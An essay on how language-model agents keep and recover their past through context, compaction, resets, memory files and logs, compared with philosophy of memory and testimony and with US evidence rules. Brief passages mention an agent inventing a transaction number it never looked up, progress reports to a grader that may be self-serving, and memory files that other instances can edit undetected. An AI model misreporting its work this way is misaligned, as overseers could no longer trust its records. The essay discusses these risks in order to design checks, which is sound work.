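# Where human record-keeping analogies break down for language-model agents

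## How a language-model agent records and recovers its past

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model generates a request for an action, such as a web search, a file edit or a bank transfer. Ordinary software carries out the action, and the model reads the result and chooses what to do next. Some agents now work on a single task for days or weeks, which produces more history than a model can read at once, so they write notes that they later read and act on. People tend to compare these notes to a diary, a ship's logbook or an accountant's ledger. The comparison is often harmless, but it misleads in four ways, most of which follow from how an agent stores its past.

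A language model can draw only on the general knowledge that training left in its weights (the model's internal numbers) and on its context window, the text it can read at one time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that the window holds all of Claude's information about a session, including the user's instructions, the files it has read, and its own replies. Several current Claude models have windows of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but weeks of work can exceed even that.

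The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tools, stores the files and controls what the model reads. In the simplest arrangement, the model keeps nothing between calls, and the harness resends the whole conversation each time with the latest result at the end. OpenAI gives developers sample programs that do this by keeping a list of messages, adding each new output and sending the list back. One run of a model with its own context is called an instance, and many instances can run from the same weights at once.

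### One payment, from the bank's reply to the note

Suppose an agent keeps the accounts of a small firm. It asks the harness to pay invoice 118. The harness sends the order to the bank, and the bank's system returns a transaction number, an amount of €2,400, a time and the status "accepted". The harness adds this reply to the context. For now the agent can check the payment about as well as any bookkeeper, because it can reread the full reply.

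The agent then writes a note: "Invoice 118 was paid on Tuesday". To do this with Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which keeps files between sessions, the model requests a new file in a directory called /memories, and the developer's application creates it and returns a one-line confirmation. This confirms that the file was created, but no step checks the note against the bank's reply. Anthropic also adds an instruction to the prompt of every agent that has the tool. The agent must look in the directory before doing anything else, record its progress there, and "ASSUME INTERRUPTION", since a reset could come at any moment and erase unrecorded progress.

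The note has "paid" where the bank's reply had "accepted", although a bank can accept an order and reject it later. It also omits the amount and the transaction number, and gives "Tuesday" without a date. A human bookkeeper in a hurry could write the same poor note, but what happens next to the bank's reply would be different.

### Compaction and reset

Compaction makes room as the context fills up by replacing a long stretch of it with a shorter summary, which the model itself usually writes. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the developer's application can request a summary, or Anthropic's server can produce one when the input reaches a set size. Anthropic's *Compaction*, an earlier page on the same feature, gives that size as 150,000 tokens by default. The default prompt on that page tells the model to write down the state of the task, the next steps and anything else useful,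 because the raw history "may not be accessible" later. An application can keep the last few turns word for word. Tuesday's reply from the bank will probably not be among them by Friday, and the summary may contain only "invoices 115 to 118 paid".

Some harnesses remove old material by rule instead. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how to clear old tool results and old "thinking blocks", the passages in which the model reasons before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, offers a similar option in Inspect, its software for running such tests. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes the default settings, which remove the results of all but the three most recent tool uses but keep the requests. This is awkward for invoice 118 because the rule removes the bank's reply, the only part of the exchange that the agent did not write. The agent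 can still see that it ordered the payment, and it can still see its own later remark that the payment went through.

OpenAI's version is harder for a person to inspect. Its compaction produces an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning forward. OpenAI calls this item "opaque" and not meant for human reading, so a person can't read it to find out what the agent still has about the invoice. The new context can also contain some earlier items unchanged.

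A reset goes further than compaction because it ends an instance's context, and the next instance starts with only what the harness loads into it. Anthropic describes compaction as letting the same agent continue on a shortened history, whereas a reset starts a fresh agent with a clean window and a handoff document, which has to contain enough for the work to go on. Suppose a new instance opens the /memories directory on Friday and reads "Invoice 118 was paid on Tuesday", but the supplier has just written to complain that no money has arrived. Nothing else in the instance's context helps it determine whether the note or the supplier is right.

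The harness also affects how much of its notes a new instance reads. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, at the start of every session. The agent opens the more detailed files only when it needs them. A note below the cut-off stays on disk but is not loaded automatically. Claude Code also stamps many of these files with the time of writing, which would help a reader work out which Tuesday the note refers to, as long as no later edit has replaced the stamp.

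The instance that writes a note may not be the one that did the work. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a background process turns earlier conversations into files of summaries, lasting entries and supporting evidence once they have been idle for a while. Users can assign a separate model to the extraction (OpenAI, *Memories*). The memory feature is off by default, and OpenAI advises users to treat it as an aid to recall and to keep binding rules elsewhere. By contrast, in July Anthropic (2026) replaced the daily summary in its chat product with individual entries that Claude reads and updates during the conversation.

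Operators can also copy an agent's conversation history. The branch command in Claude Code duplicates a conversation and leaves the original intact, so two instances can each have a record of paying invoice 118 when only one payment was made. Anthropic warns that if a user opens the same conversation in two terminals without branching, the messages from both interleave in one transcript.

### What else carries the past forward

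Notes and context are two of six things that can carry Tuesday's payment into the following week.

| Carrier | What it holds about invoice 118 | Can the agent normally consult it? |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The bank's reply, until compaction, clearing or a reset removes it | Yes, while it lasts |
| Cached computation | Intermediate results from processing the context | No; it only speeds up reading |
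| Notes | "Invoice 118 was paid on Tuesday" | Yes, if the harness loads them or the agent opens them |
| Raw log | The payment order and the bank's reply, word for word | Only if the harness gives access |
| Changes in the world | The bank's entry for the transaction, the supplier's account | Yes, with a working tool and permission |
| Weights after later training | At most a faint influence | No |

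The raw log is the harness's verbatim record of messages, tool calls and tool results. Claude Code writes one continuously to files on the user's machine. Anthropic notes that when a user resumes a session that went through compaction, Claude Code loads the latest summary, the messages that compaction left alone and everything since, but not the messages that were summarised. The bank's reply is then still on the user's machine but not in the agent's context. In Inspect, too, compaction changes the model's input while the harness keeps the full history.

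Some harnesses let the agent read the log. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, from April 2026, describes a hosted service that keeps an append-only log of everything that happened, called the session. The harness adds entries at the end without changing earlier ones. The log sits outside the context window, and the function getEvents() returns chosen stretches of it, such as the events leading up to a particular action. An agent with this function could retrieve Tuesday's entries, find the word "accepted" and see that its note had overstated what happened. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* adds that a whole run can be reconstructed from the same log at any point. However, the agent has to ask for the right stretch, and it has little reason to do so when its note looks complete.

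Logs also expire. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a retention period but keeps the agent's memory files, so the note about invoice 118 can remain after the only local copy of the bank's reply is gone. OpenAI's *Chronicle*, which makes notes for Codex from captures of the user's screen, stores the captures on the device temporarily but keeps the notes as local files. Both policies have good reasons, including privacy and disk space, but a claim may remain after the material behind it is deleted.

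The best evidence of what happened is often outside the agent's log. Anthropic's guidance on testing agents distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the invoice, the equivalent is the bank's list of transactions, which is a better check than the account balance because other payments also change the balance. Even an agent with a perfect log may need the bank's records after a crash. Claude Code does not repeat a tool call that was still running when the program stopped. If the program stopped after the order reached the bank but before the reply came back, the log contains an order with no result, and only the bank's records can show whether the money moved. Other events leave less evidence. A web page may have changed since the agent read it, and a temperature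 reading is lost unless somebody stored it.

When a model processes a text, the server can cache the intermediate results so that a later request beginning with the same text doesn't repeat the work. These results are computed from the text in the context, so they are not a hidden memory with a separate account of what happened. Once compaction replaces part of the text, the cached results for that part no longer match the new context.

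Weights normally stay fixed during a run. A developer may later train a model on material from earlier runs, and according to OpenAI's page on Chronicle, OpenAI may use the contents of memories to improve its models if the user's settings allow it. A model trained this way might behave slightly differently because of invoice 118, but it could not look the invoice up, and it could not reliably tell whether an impression of the payment came from the bank's reply or from the agent's own note.

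An agent's notes are often the only trace of its past that it can read, but other records usually exist. Whether the agent can read them is mostly a design decision, and the designer of a harness can often give it the log of an earlier day. A person's memory of a forgotten day can't be restored by changing a setting.

### Four differences and the outside perspective

With these mechanics in place, the four points at which the comparison with human record-keeping misleads are short to state:

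1. A diarist who rereads an entry usually remembers something of the day as well, while an agent may have no memory of an event beyond its notes.
2. A bookkeeper works among colleagues, customers and auditors who have seen some of the same events, while an agent by default has no independent witness who also reads its notes.
3. An agent may trust a text because it wrote it, or because the text resembles what it would have written.
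4. An operator can reset an agent or copy it, so "I paid the invoice" in a note does not point to one continuous person who was there.

The third is a claim about behaviour, and only experiments can show how strong the tendency is. The other three follow from how harnesses work, though a designer can change how much each matters.

In these situations, the agent lacks an outside perspective, which is a way to check a record without relying on that record. Human institutions get this from things like receipts and audits. An outside perspective consists of independent evidence and independent judgement. Independent evidence is information about the event that reached the checker by a route other than the record. The bank's list of transactions is independent evidence about invoice 118 because what the agent wrote doesn't affect whether the bank has an entry for it. Independent judgement is an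 assessment by a reader who does not share the writer's commitments or errors. An accountant provides it by reading the note next to the bank's reply and asking whether "accepted" really means "paid".

Independent evidence and an independent reader can each be present without the other. If the agent fetches the bank's reply from the raw log, it has evidence that does not depend on the note, but it may again misread "accepted" as "paid". An accountant who has only the note can object that it lacks an amount, a date and a transaction number, but she cannot tell whether the supplier got the money.

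It is also easy to count one source twice. Suppose the compaction summary and the note both record the payment. The same model wrote both, and the note may have been in its context when it wrote the summary. Inspect allows a different model to write the summary, which may add some independent judgement, but that model works from the same context. If the bank's reply is no longer there, it can only summarise the agent's account. Or suppose the agent emailed the supplier on Wednesday to announce the payment, and a clerk there marked the invoice as settled because of the email. The supplier's ledger now agrees with the note, but although a person at another firm made the entry, the information in it came from the agent.

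## Why reading a diary differs from remembering

On Friday a new instance of an agent reads "Invoice 118 was paid on Tuesday". A human bookkeeper who had made the payment would believe this because she remembered making it, while a colleague who had been away would believe it on her word. Reading one's own notes resembles both remembering and being told. Philosophers have long argued about which it is closer to, mostly with people in mind, and the answer affects what an agent needs before it acts on a note.

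### The detective, the police chief and the diary

David James Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* (2015), uses a murder case to set out the problem. A detective examines his clues and concludes that Professor Plum did it. Later he tells the chief of police, without rethinking the clues. Years afterwards, he has forgotten both the clues and the conclusion, and he finds an old diary in which he wrote that Plum did it.

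Suppose a detective concludes from the clues that Plum committed the crime, and tells his chief. Whether the detective ought to believe this depends on the clues, which are still his reasons even when he isn't thinking about them. The chief has never seen the clues and knows only what the detective told him, so he needs grounds for thinking that the detective is sincere and tends to get such things right. If the detective later forgets the clues and reads his conclusion in his diary, he is in the same position as the chief. He learns what someone once concluded, but he no longer has the clues, even though he drew the conclusion himself.

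Barnett claims that the belief of a listener or a diary reader depends on their grounds for trusting the source, not on the source's own reasons. These grounds need not include a record of the detective's past cases. Barnett leaves open that people may have a default right to trust a speaker until something counts against doing so.

### Two accounts of remembering

Philosophers disagree more about the detective who simply remembers. Barnett uses the term "diary model" for the view that remembering works like reading a diary. On this view, the detective first notices that he seems to remember it was Plum. This is evidence about the murder only if he has grounds to think that his apparent memories match his earlier judgements, and that those judgements tend to be true. Barnett traces the model to Descartes and finds it in several recent philosophers, including John Pollock. Pollock argues that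 people can think about only roughly seven items at once, so nobody still has a whole argument in mind when she reaches its conclusion. He therefore counts the early steps only as things she seems to remember.

Barnett defends the rival account, preservativism, whose best-known source is the philosopher Tyler Burge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* describes what Burge calls purely preservative memory, which keeps an earlier thought available for later use, along with its warrant, meaning whatever made it reasonable to accept. Someone working through a long proof can rely at line 40 on what she established at line 3. Burge argues that without such memory, reasoning over time would be impossible, because she would have to acquire the warrant for line 3 again each time she used it. He adds that people can have a warrant without being able to state or even understand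 it.

Barnett agrees with Burge about memory but not about testimony. He reads Burge as holding that a speaker's reasons can pass to a listener along with the belief, and he thinks this is a mistake.

### Why the writer's reasons do not pass to the reader

Suppose Sherlock and Clouseau each tell a listener something, on unrelated matters. Sherlock is reliable and has good reasons for his claim, and Clouseau is unreliable and has none, but the listener has no evidence that favours either man. Barnett's argument runs as follows:

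1. If a speaker's reasons passed to the listener, she ought to believe Sherlock and ought not to believe Clouseau.
2. If she ought not to believe Clouseau's claim, she ought to withhold belief from it.
3. She would then have to believe Sherlock while withholding belief from Clouseau.
4. That combination is irrational, because nothing she knows separates the two men.
5. So the speakers' reasons can't make one of her beliefs better justified than the other.

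O means "ought", B means "believe" and W means "withhold belief from"; p is Sherlock's claim and q is Clouseau's. The premises are O(¬Bq) → O(Wq) and O¬(Bp ∧ Wq). Given that obligations can be combined and can't conflict, O(Bp) and O(¬Bq) cannot both hold.

The main opponents are reliabilists, who hold that whether a belief is justified depends on whether its source is reliable, even if the believer can't tell. They can accept different verdicts on Sherlock and Clouseau. Barnett points out that they already make an exception when the listener has strong reasons to doubt a source, and he finds it odd to consider her point of view in that case but not in this one. A determined reliabilist could still separate justified belief from rational belief. But an agent deciding what to do about an invoice can't use a fact about reliability that it has no way to learn.

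Suppose a woman forms one belief on Monday for good reasons and another on Tuesday for bad ones. On Wednesday she recalls both beliefs without reviewing her reasons, though she still remembers them. It is reasonable to judge the second belief more harshly than the first, because she can still go back over the bad reasons and drop the belief.

Suppose she wrote both conclusions in a diary, along with her reasons, and then forgot all of it. Years later she reads the two conclusions but not the pages with the reasons. She is in the same position as the person listening to Sherlock and Clouseau. Her reasons are a few pages away, but Barnett does not count reasons that a person could easily get as reasons that she has. It also makes no difference that she wrote the entries, because even if she is to blame for the bad one, that doesn't help her find out which one it is.

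Barnett explains the difference by what the belief is based on. Memory preserves an old belief on its original basis, whereas the diary reader, who had no belief about the matter a minute earlier, forms one because of what she reads.

### The same test on an agent's notes

Suppose the accounts agent also paid invoice 117 on Tuesday. The bank replied "settled" to that order and "accepted" to the order for invoice 118, and the agent wrote "paid" in both notes. After a reset, the next instance reads both notes and has no more reason to doubt the one for invoice 118, which rests on a misreading, than the one for invoice 117, which rests on good evidence.

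Barnett's argument about people also applies to language models, even though philosophers dispute whether models have beliefs, if the question is only what information the instance can use to answer the supplier's complaint. A person is sometimes in the position of the detective who remembers and sometimes in that of the detective with the diary. An instance after a reset is always in the second position, because it has nothing from Tuesday except what it reads. The raw log may contain both of the bank's replies, but like unread pages of the diary, they become the instance's reasons only when it fetches them.

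Barnett thinks that the diary model is false of people. For an agent after a reset, it is close to a literal description.

### Otto's notebook

Barnett's detective finds a diary he had lost for years. By contrast, Anthropic's memory tool comes with an instruction to open the memory directory before doing anything else. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that such regular use can make a notebook part of a person's memory.

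They compare two people on their way to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to the same place. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto did too, since the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They name four features of the case that support this:

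| Feature | Otto | An agent after a reset |
|---|---|---|
| Constant availability: he rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant | He carries the notebook everywhere | Depends on the harness and on how often the model looks |
| Easy access | He finds the page without difficulty | Good for notes that the harness loads, worse for the rest |
| Automatic endorsement | He accepts what he reads | Depends on the model and its instructions |
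| Past endorsement: the entry is there because he once consciously accepted it | He wrote it when he learned it | Uncertain, since another instance or a background process may have written it |

Clark and Chalmers doubt that the fourth feature is necessary, but they treat the first three as crucial. A book that Otto consulted only once would be a much weaker case. They also consider Twin Otto, who wrote "51st Street" by mistake. On their view, he believes the museum is on 51st Street, and he walks there. The note about invoice 118 would be the same kind of false belief.

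In *The Narrow Mind*, a draft reply, Brie Gertler agrees that Otto's notebook has the same status as ordinary stored beliefs, but she concludes that neither is part of the mind in the strict sense, which contains only what a person is thinking or feeling at the time. The notebook affects what Otto does only by changing what he thinks when he reads it. If Twin Otto misread the "51st" in his notebook as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street.

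Gertler also uses imagined cases against Clark and Chalmers. In one, a demon controls Elsa's thoughts. It is always present and puts beliefs directly into her mind. She can't help accepting them, and she once gave the demon general permission to do this. All four conditions seem to hold, but Elsa would surely regard the demon as something outside her. Another case concerns the idea that people have special access to their own minds that others lack. Someone secretly replaces Otto's notebook for an hour with a copy that differs in one address. The copy is there too briefly for its contents to count as his beliefs, but Otto reads it exactly as he would the original. If he looks up that address to find out what he has believed all along, he gets the wrong answer. He has to assume that he has the right notebook, as would anyone else who used it to find out what he believes.

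One drawback of Gertler's own position is that it reduces a person to whatever is going through her mind at the moment, and Gertler only sketches what would then hold a person together over time. Even if she is wrong about that, the replaced notebook matters because Otto can't tell by reading it whether it is the one that holds his beliefs, and he accepts an altered copy just as readily. This is an ordinary risk for an agent, since several instances may share a memory directory and any program with permission can edit the files between sessions.

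Barnett doubts that Otto's notebook works like memory, but his reply doesn't depend on this. In his version of the story, Otto writes down both the museum's address and the name of the trusted person who gave it to him. If Otto already believes on Tuesday that the museum is on 53rd Street, his reason must be what that person told him, because he hasn't looked in the notebook yet. Barnett therefore accepts that if the notebook extends Otto's mind, it also extends his reasons, and his case is like remembering.

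Even if the agent's notes were memory in this sense, its belief about invoice 118 would be as badly founded on Friday as it was on Tuesday, because it would still rest on the word "accepted". The agent's note also omits where the information came from, which Otto's diary included. When a person no longer has any of their reasons, the case is one of forgotten evidence, which Barnett sets aside as harder.

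### The habit that makes notes work

Automatic endorsement is the condition that matters most for safety. In *Memory in the Loop*, Yusuf Khan and Carlo Lipizzi (2026) apply Clark and Chalmers's conditions to language agents. They treat constant availability and easy access largely as a matter of speed. They argue that whether an agent consults and endorses what it has stored depends on how its designers build the loop around the model.

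In one of Khan and Lipizzi's experiments, a guard checked a store of past actions before each new action, to catch repeats. With a store that answered almost instantly, the agent repeated none of 12 actions. When each lookup took 110 milliseconds and the time allowed for memory stayed the same, the guard had no time for any lookups, and the average rose to 7.2 repeats. In other runs, the model itself decided when to look. It saved up to 17 items but read the store only once per run, so it never retrieved some of the facts it had saved. Khan and Lipizzi count the guard as extended memory because its code consults the store and acts on the answer every time, but they do not make that claim for the store the model read only once.

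A similar guard could check the accounts agent's payments and refuse any invoice that the notes list as paid. This would prevent the firm from paying invoice 117 twice. It would also block payment of invoice 118, which the notes wrongly list as paid although the supplier is still owed €2,400, and a more dependable guard would block it more consistently. On Clark and Chalmers's view, notes become memory partly because their reader accepts them without checking. That habit makes the notes useful, but it also leads the reader to act on wrong ones.

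One possible response is to deny that memory requires automatic endorsement. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes a man called Dotto who always recalls people's names correctly but never trusts the names that come to mind. If Dotto still remembers the names, an agent could question its notes and still count as remembering. It would then need something other than the notes to check them against.

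Computer scientists who write about agents use both pictures. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines an agent's memory as stored state that counts as part of its continuing identity, including its beliefs. It also requires the agent to weigh where each memory came from, as the chief should with the detective's report. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents did and why, treats items in memory as evidence and recommends keeping each item's origin, changes and later influence open to inspection. This suits Barnett's diary reader because it gives her evidence besides the entry itself.

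### Human memory also rebuilds the past

Many psychologists would object to the favorable picture of human memory given so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) describes a broad shift in psychology from treating memory as storage to treating it as construction. For example, people who see part of a scene may later remember parts that were outside their view. Some philosophers go further and defend a simulation theory. In one version, remembering means accurately imagining a past event by a reliable process, which need not draw on any stored trace of that event.

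Critics have used this evidence against Burge. According to Krista Lawlor's *Memory, Anaphora, and Content Preservation*, David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith argued that because memory is reconstructive, every inference depends partly on experience for its justification. Lawlor defends Burge, but she accepts that his defenders have to say what mechanism preserves the content of a thought. She proposes a kind of thought that refers back to an earlier one, much as a pronoun refers back to a name.

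The objection narrows the gap between people and agents by casting doubt on human memory. Barnett limits his argument to easy cases, in which a person keeps both a belief and its evidence over a short period. He expects the diary model to contain some truth about harder cases. A detective with a faint memory of a case from years ago may need grounds for trusting that memory, much as he would for trusting his diary. The objection is therefore still a reason to doubt that having been there makes a person a good witness, but it gives an agent no new grounds for trusting its notes.

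The causal theory of memory, which is more traditional than simulation theory, requires the right kind of causal link between an event and the memory of it. The philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher imagined a man who sees something happen, describes it to a friend and then forgets it. The friend tells him the story, he forgets being told, and later he seems to remember the event. The event did cause what is now in his mind, but by the wrong route, so on their theory he isn't remembering. Information that an agent writes in its notes and later reads back takes a similar route. Simulation theory doesn't require that causal link, so an instance on Friday that reliably and accurately reconstructed Tuesday from its notes might count as remembering it. But the instance would still need some reason to think that the process was reliable, and the theory doesn't supply one.

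Human memories carry clues to their origin. Memories of real events tend to contain more detail than memories of imagined ones, and people use such differences, with some mistakes, to tell them apart. The word "paid" in a file offers no such clue to whether a payment was made. A file does stay the same over time, as human memory may not, but so do any mistakes in it. Repeated compaction can remove even this stability, since a model may rewrite the summary each time.

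### When the reasons are still in the context

An agent that relies on its own earlier conclusion may still have the reasons for it. Until the context is compacted or cleared, it contains both the bank's reply and the agent's remark that the invoice is paid. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls everything in the context window the agent's working memory. By that description, the agent resembles the detective talking to the chief, who has stated a conclusion and still has the clues.

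Here the model receives the clues as well as the conclusion on every call. One could still argue that it remembers nothing, because *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes language models as functions whose output depends only on their input. Each call would then be another reading of the diary. But Barnett's diary reader has a problem because she reads the conclusion without the reasons. If she read both, she would have the reasons too, whether or not this counts as remembering.

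This objection is correct, and it means the diary comparison applies only once the reasons have left the agent's context. That can happen well before a reset, for instance when Inspect's default rule clears the bank's reply in the middle of a run.

### A reader with the same weights

A chief reading a detective's notes may hardly know the detective, but an instance reading notes by another instance of the same model shares the writer's general knowledge and has much the same habits of phrasing. It may understand an abbreviation that would puzzle anyone else, and it may be able to work out what the writer would normally have checked before writing "paid".

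The objection is partly right. On Barnett's argument, a diary reader needs grounds for trusting the writer, and knowing the writer well can provide them. Such a reader may therefore start with a better estimate of how reliable the notes are in general. But the same model wrote the notes about invoices 117 and 118, so what the reader knows about that model's usual care applies equally to both and can't show which note is wrong.

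Shared weights can also make the mistake harder to see. If the model tends to treat "accepted" as "paid", the reader is likely to find nothing odd in a note that does the same, while an accountant with different habits might ask what the bank replied. Only experiments can show how far models recognise their own text and whether they judge it too kindly. The reader may also be wrong about who wrote the note. In Codex, a different model can extract the memories. Instances that share a directory are like Otto and his twin Ingo, whom Gertler imagines sharing one notebook and being unable to tell which of them wrote an entry.

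If the agent had copied the bank's own wording into the two notes, "settled" in one and "accepted" in the other, the next instance would have a reason to treat them differently. It would still be relying on the earlier instance to have copied the words correctly.

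## What human record-keeping rules assume about the record keeper

Courts often hear from witnesses who have forgotten an event and have only a note of it. Lawyers, accountants, scientists and editors have all developed rules for deciding when to rely on such notes. Most of these rules depend on something outside the note, such as a person who can answer questions or another firm's books, rather than on improving the note itself. An agent may have neither of these outside sources.

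The Federal Rules of Evidence determine what a judge or jury may hear in US federal courts. The committee that drafted them wrote in its notes, printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013), that the value of testimony depends on the witness's perception, memory and narration. In the case of invoice 118, the agent's perception was its reading of the bank's reply on Tuesday, a file served as its memory, and its narration was the word "paid". To expose mistakes at any of these stages, courts prefer witnesses to testify under oath, in front of the judge or jury, and subject to cross-examination. The committee put the most weight on cross-examination, though it called confidence in it a "belief, or perhaps hope".

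Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies. The exceptions for written records are useful here because they set out when a record can replace live testimony.

### A witness who has forgotten

Suppose a human bookkeeper sent the payment and wrote the note but has since forgotten both, and the supplier sues the firm for the €2,400. The firm's lawyer can first try to revive her memory. Under the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Section 612. Writing or object used to refresh memory* (2026), a witness whose memory is exhausted may look at any writing or other object that helps. The note might remind the bookkeeper that the bank's website failed that morning and that she had to enter the order twice. She would then testify from memory. The American Bar Association explains that the evidence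 in such a case is the witness's testimony, not the note.

Rule 612, the federal rule on this practice, protects the other side by letting the supplier's lawyer inspect the note, question the bookkeeper about it and put the relevant parts in evidence.

An instance that opens the note on Friday has no memory of Tuesday for the note to revive. It may tell the supplier "I paid that on Tuesday" as if it remembered, but it is only repeating the file. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's commentary on Rule 612, if a witness has no present memory, the court has to judge the writing under the hearsay rules instead. In a case noted under the same rule, reciting a police report that described text messages would have been inadmissible hearsay, but the complainant could recall substantial details of the messages.

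A similar test works on an agent. The supplier can ask for something the note omits. The bookkeeper might mention the trouble with the website. The instance has no transaction number in its context, so if it gives one without looking it up, it has made it up.

A note can still help an agent find better evidence. If the note had included the transaction number, the instance could have looked up the order in the bank's records and relied on those. A mistake elsewhere in the note would then have mattered much less.

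If the note does not revive the bookkeeper's memory, the lawyer can offer the note itself under Rule 803(5), on recorded recollection. The conditions are:

- The witness once knew about the matter but can no longer recall it well enough to testify fully and accurately.
- She made or adopted the record while the matter was fresh in her memory.
- The record accurately reflects what she knew.

The agent certainly wrote the note while the matter was fresh, because the bank's reply was still in the context. It is less clear whether the witness "once knew", since the instance answering questions on Friday is not the one that received the reply. The accuracy requirement is the most problematic of the three.

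The committee deliberately left open how a witness shows that a record was accurate. A bookkeeper who has forgotten the payment may still remember that she never wrote "paid" until the bank had confirmed a transfer. She may also recognise her initials and know that she initials only what she has checked. In both cases she vouches for the note from her memory of how she worked. The Friday instance has no such memory, so even if it can read an instruction to check every payment, it can't recall following it.

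The agent could try to work out what it would normally have done. Courts accept similar reasoning about people. Under Rule 406, evidence of a habit can help prove what someone did on a particular occasion, even without an eyewitness. The agent's operator could give the same model a thousand bank replies with the status "accepted" and count how often it writes "paid", a test nobody could run on the bookkeeper. A high count would be a good reason to distrust the note about invoice 118, but an instance can't get that evidence by reading its notes and reflecting on its own character.

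Rule 803(5) also covers a record of an event that one person observed and another wrote down. This resembles having one instance do the work while a background process writes the memory file. The observer can testify that she reported the event correctly, and the writer can testify that he copied her report correctly. After a reset, neither the instance nor the process is available to confirm its part.

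### Records that nobody remembers making

No bookkeeper could remember all of the thousands of payments a firm makes, so Rule 803(6) lets a court accept routine business records without hearing from anyone who remembers the transaction. A custodian, someone who knows how the firm keeps its records, can explain the system in court or certify the records in writing. The rule's advisory committee attributed the reliability of such records to systematic checking, the habits of precision that regular work produces, the firm's own reliance on the records, and an employee's continuing duty to be accurate.

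This rule suits agents better because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory of the payment. It also separates an agent's notes from the raw log that the harness keeps:

| Condition in Rule 803(6) | The note "Invoice 118 was paid on Tuesday" | The raw log |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information, at or near the time | Prompt, but "someone" is hard to apply to an instance | The harness stores the bank's own reply on arrival |
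| It belongs to a regularly conducted activity | Yes, if the agent regularly keeps the accounts | Yes |
| Making such records is a regular practice | Only if the agent writes one for every payment | Yes, if the harness logs every tool call |
| A custodian or other qualified witness can explain it | An engineer can explain the storage, but hardly the choice of "paid" | An engineer can explain the whole process |
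| The other side does not show a lack of trustworthiness | The bank's reply casts doubt on it | Sound, unless someone could have edited the log |

Under Rule 803(7), a missing entry can also help prove that something did not happen, if the firm regularly recorded things of that kind. If the harness logs every order and the log contains no order for invoice 119, the agent probably never tried to pay it. The absence of a note about invoice 119 is much weaker evidence, because the model decides what to write down and compaction may later drop a note it did write.

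A business record is only as reliable as the person who supplied the information. In *Johnson v. Lutz*, a 1930 New York case, the court excluded a police report that included information from a bystander. The officer had a duty to report accurately but the bystander did not, and according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's text of the notes, even careful recording can't make up for that. Like the officer, the supplier's clerk who relied on the agent's email recorded information properly, but it came from outside the business.

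Rule 805 requires every link in such a chain to qualify separately. A compaction summary may draw on a note, which draws on the bank's reply. That reply comes from a routine system that the bank itself relies on. If "accepted" became "paid" in the note, even a careful summary will preserve the error.

Courts also consider why a record was made. In *Palmer v. Hoffman*, the trustees of a railway defended themselves over a level-crossing accident by offering the train driver's report of it. The US Supreme Court upheld the report's exclusion in 1943 because he had prepared it for use in a lawsuit and not for running trains. The lower court had called his statement "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". A dissenting judge there objected that this reasoning could exclude almost any grocer's account book, since most records serve whoever keeps them. The committee that drafted the Federal Rules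 of Evidence later left judges to decide such cases individually. The same doubt applies to an agent's progress report to someone who will grade its work, and applies less to a plain entry made after each payment.

### When the record keeper is not a person

Rule 801 defines a statement as an assertion that a person makes and intends as one. An agent's note that the invoice was paid may therefore not be hearsay, because no person asserted it. The ban on hearsay would then not apply to the note, but neither would the conditions that make a human record worth admitting as evidence. An oath would not help either, because Rule 603 requires the promise to testify truthfully to be in a form "designed to impress that duty on the witness's conscience", and nobody knows how to do this with a language model.

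US courts rely more on evidence about the process when they assess the output of machines. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate an item by describing the process or system that produced it and showing that it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay, discusses the complaint that this wording confuses authentication with reliability. For example, a secure timestamp could prove that the agent marked invoice 118 "paid" on Tuesday, even if the supplier had not received the money.

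US rule-makers have considered a stricter test. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* describes a rule that would hold some machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert witnesses, which includes sufficient facts and reliable methods. The committee responsible sent the proposal back for revision and more study this June, according to the law firm Proskauer. It could not take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The rule would cover only output that resembles an expert's opinion, so it probably wouldn't apply to a note that an invoice was paid.

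### The witnessed laboratory notebook

Scientists who may want to patent a discovery have traditionally used bound notebooks with numbered pages. They write in ink, date each entry and strike out mistakes with a single line so the errors stay legible. A colleague who isn't one of the inventors then signs and dates the page, often under the words "read and understood".

The binding and ink of a paper notebook are physical safeguards, since removing, inserting or altering a page leaves a mark. An ordinary text file has no such safeguards. An agent can replace a line in its memory file, and the next instance will see only the new version. Software can preserve earlier versions, but someone has to set it up and keep the agent from altering them.

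US patent law long favoured the first person to make an invention, so rival inventors fought over dates, and courts wanted corroboration from someone other than the inventor. In *Hahn v. Wong* (1989), the federal appeals court for patents held that when colleagues read and sign notebook pages, their signatures show only that the pages existed on a certain date and do not corroborate what is written on them.

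A colleague who had watched or repeated the experiment could have confirmed more. For the accounts agent, the equivalent of "read and understood" is a timestamp, or a second agent that reads the note and finds it clear. Either can show that the note existed on Tuesday, but to confirm the payment, the second agent would have to check the bank's reply or records.

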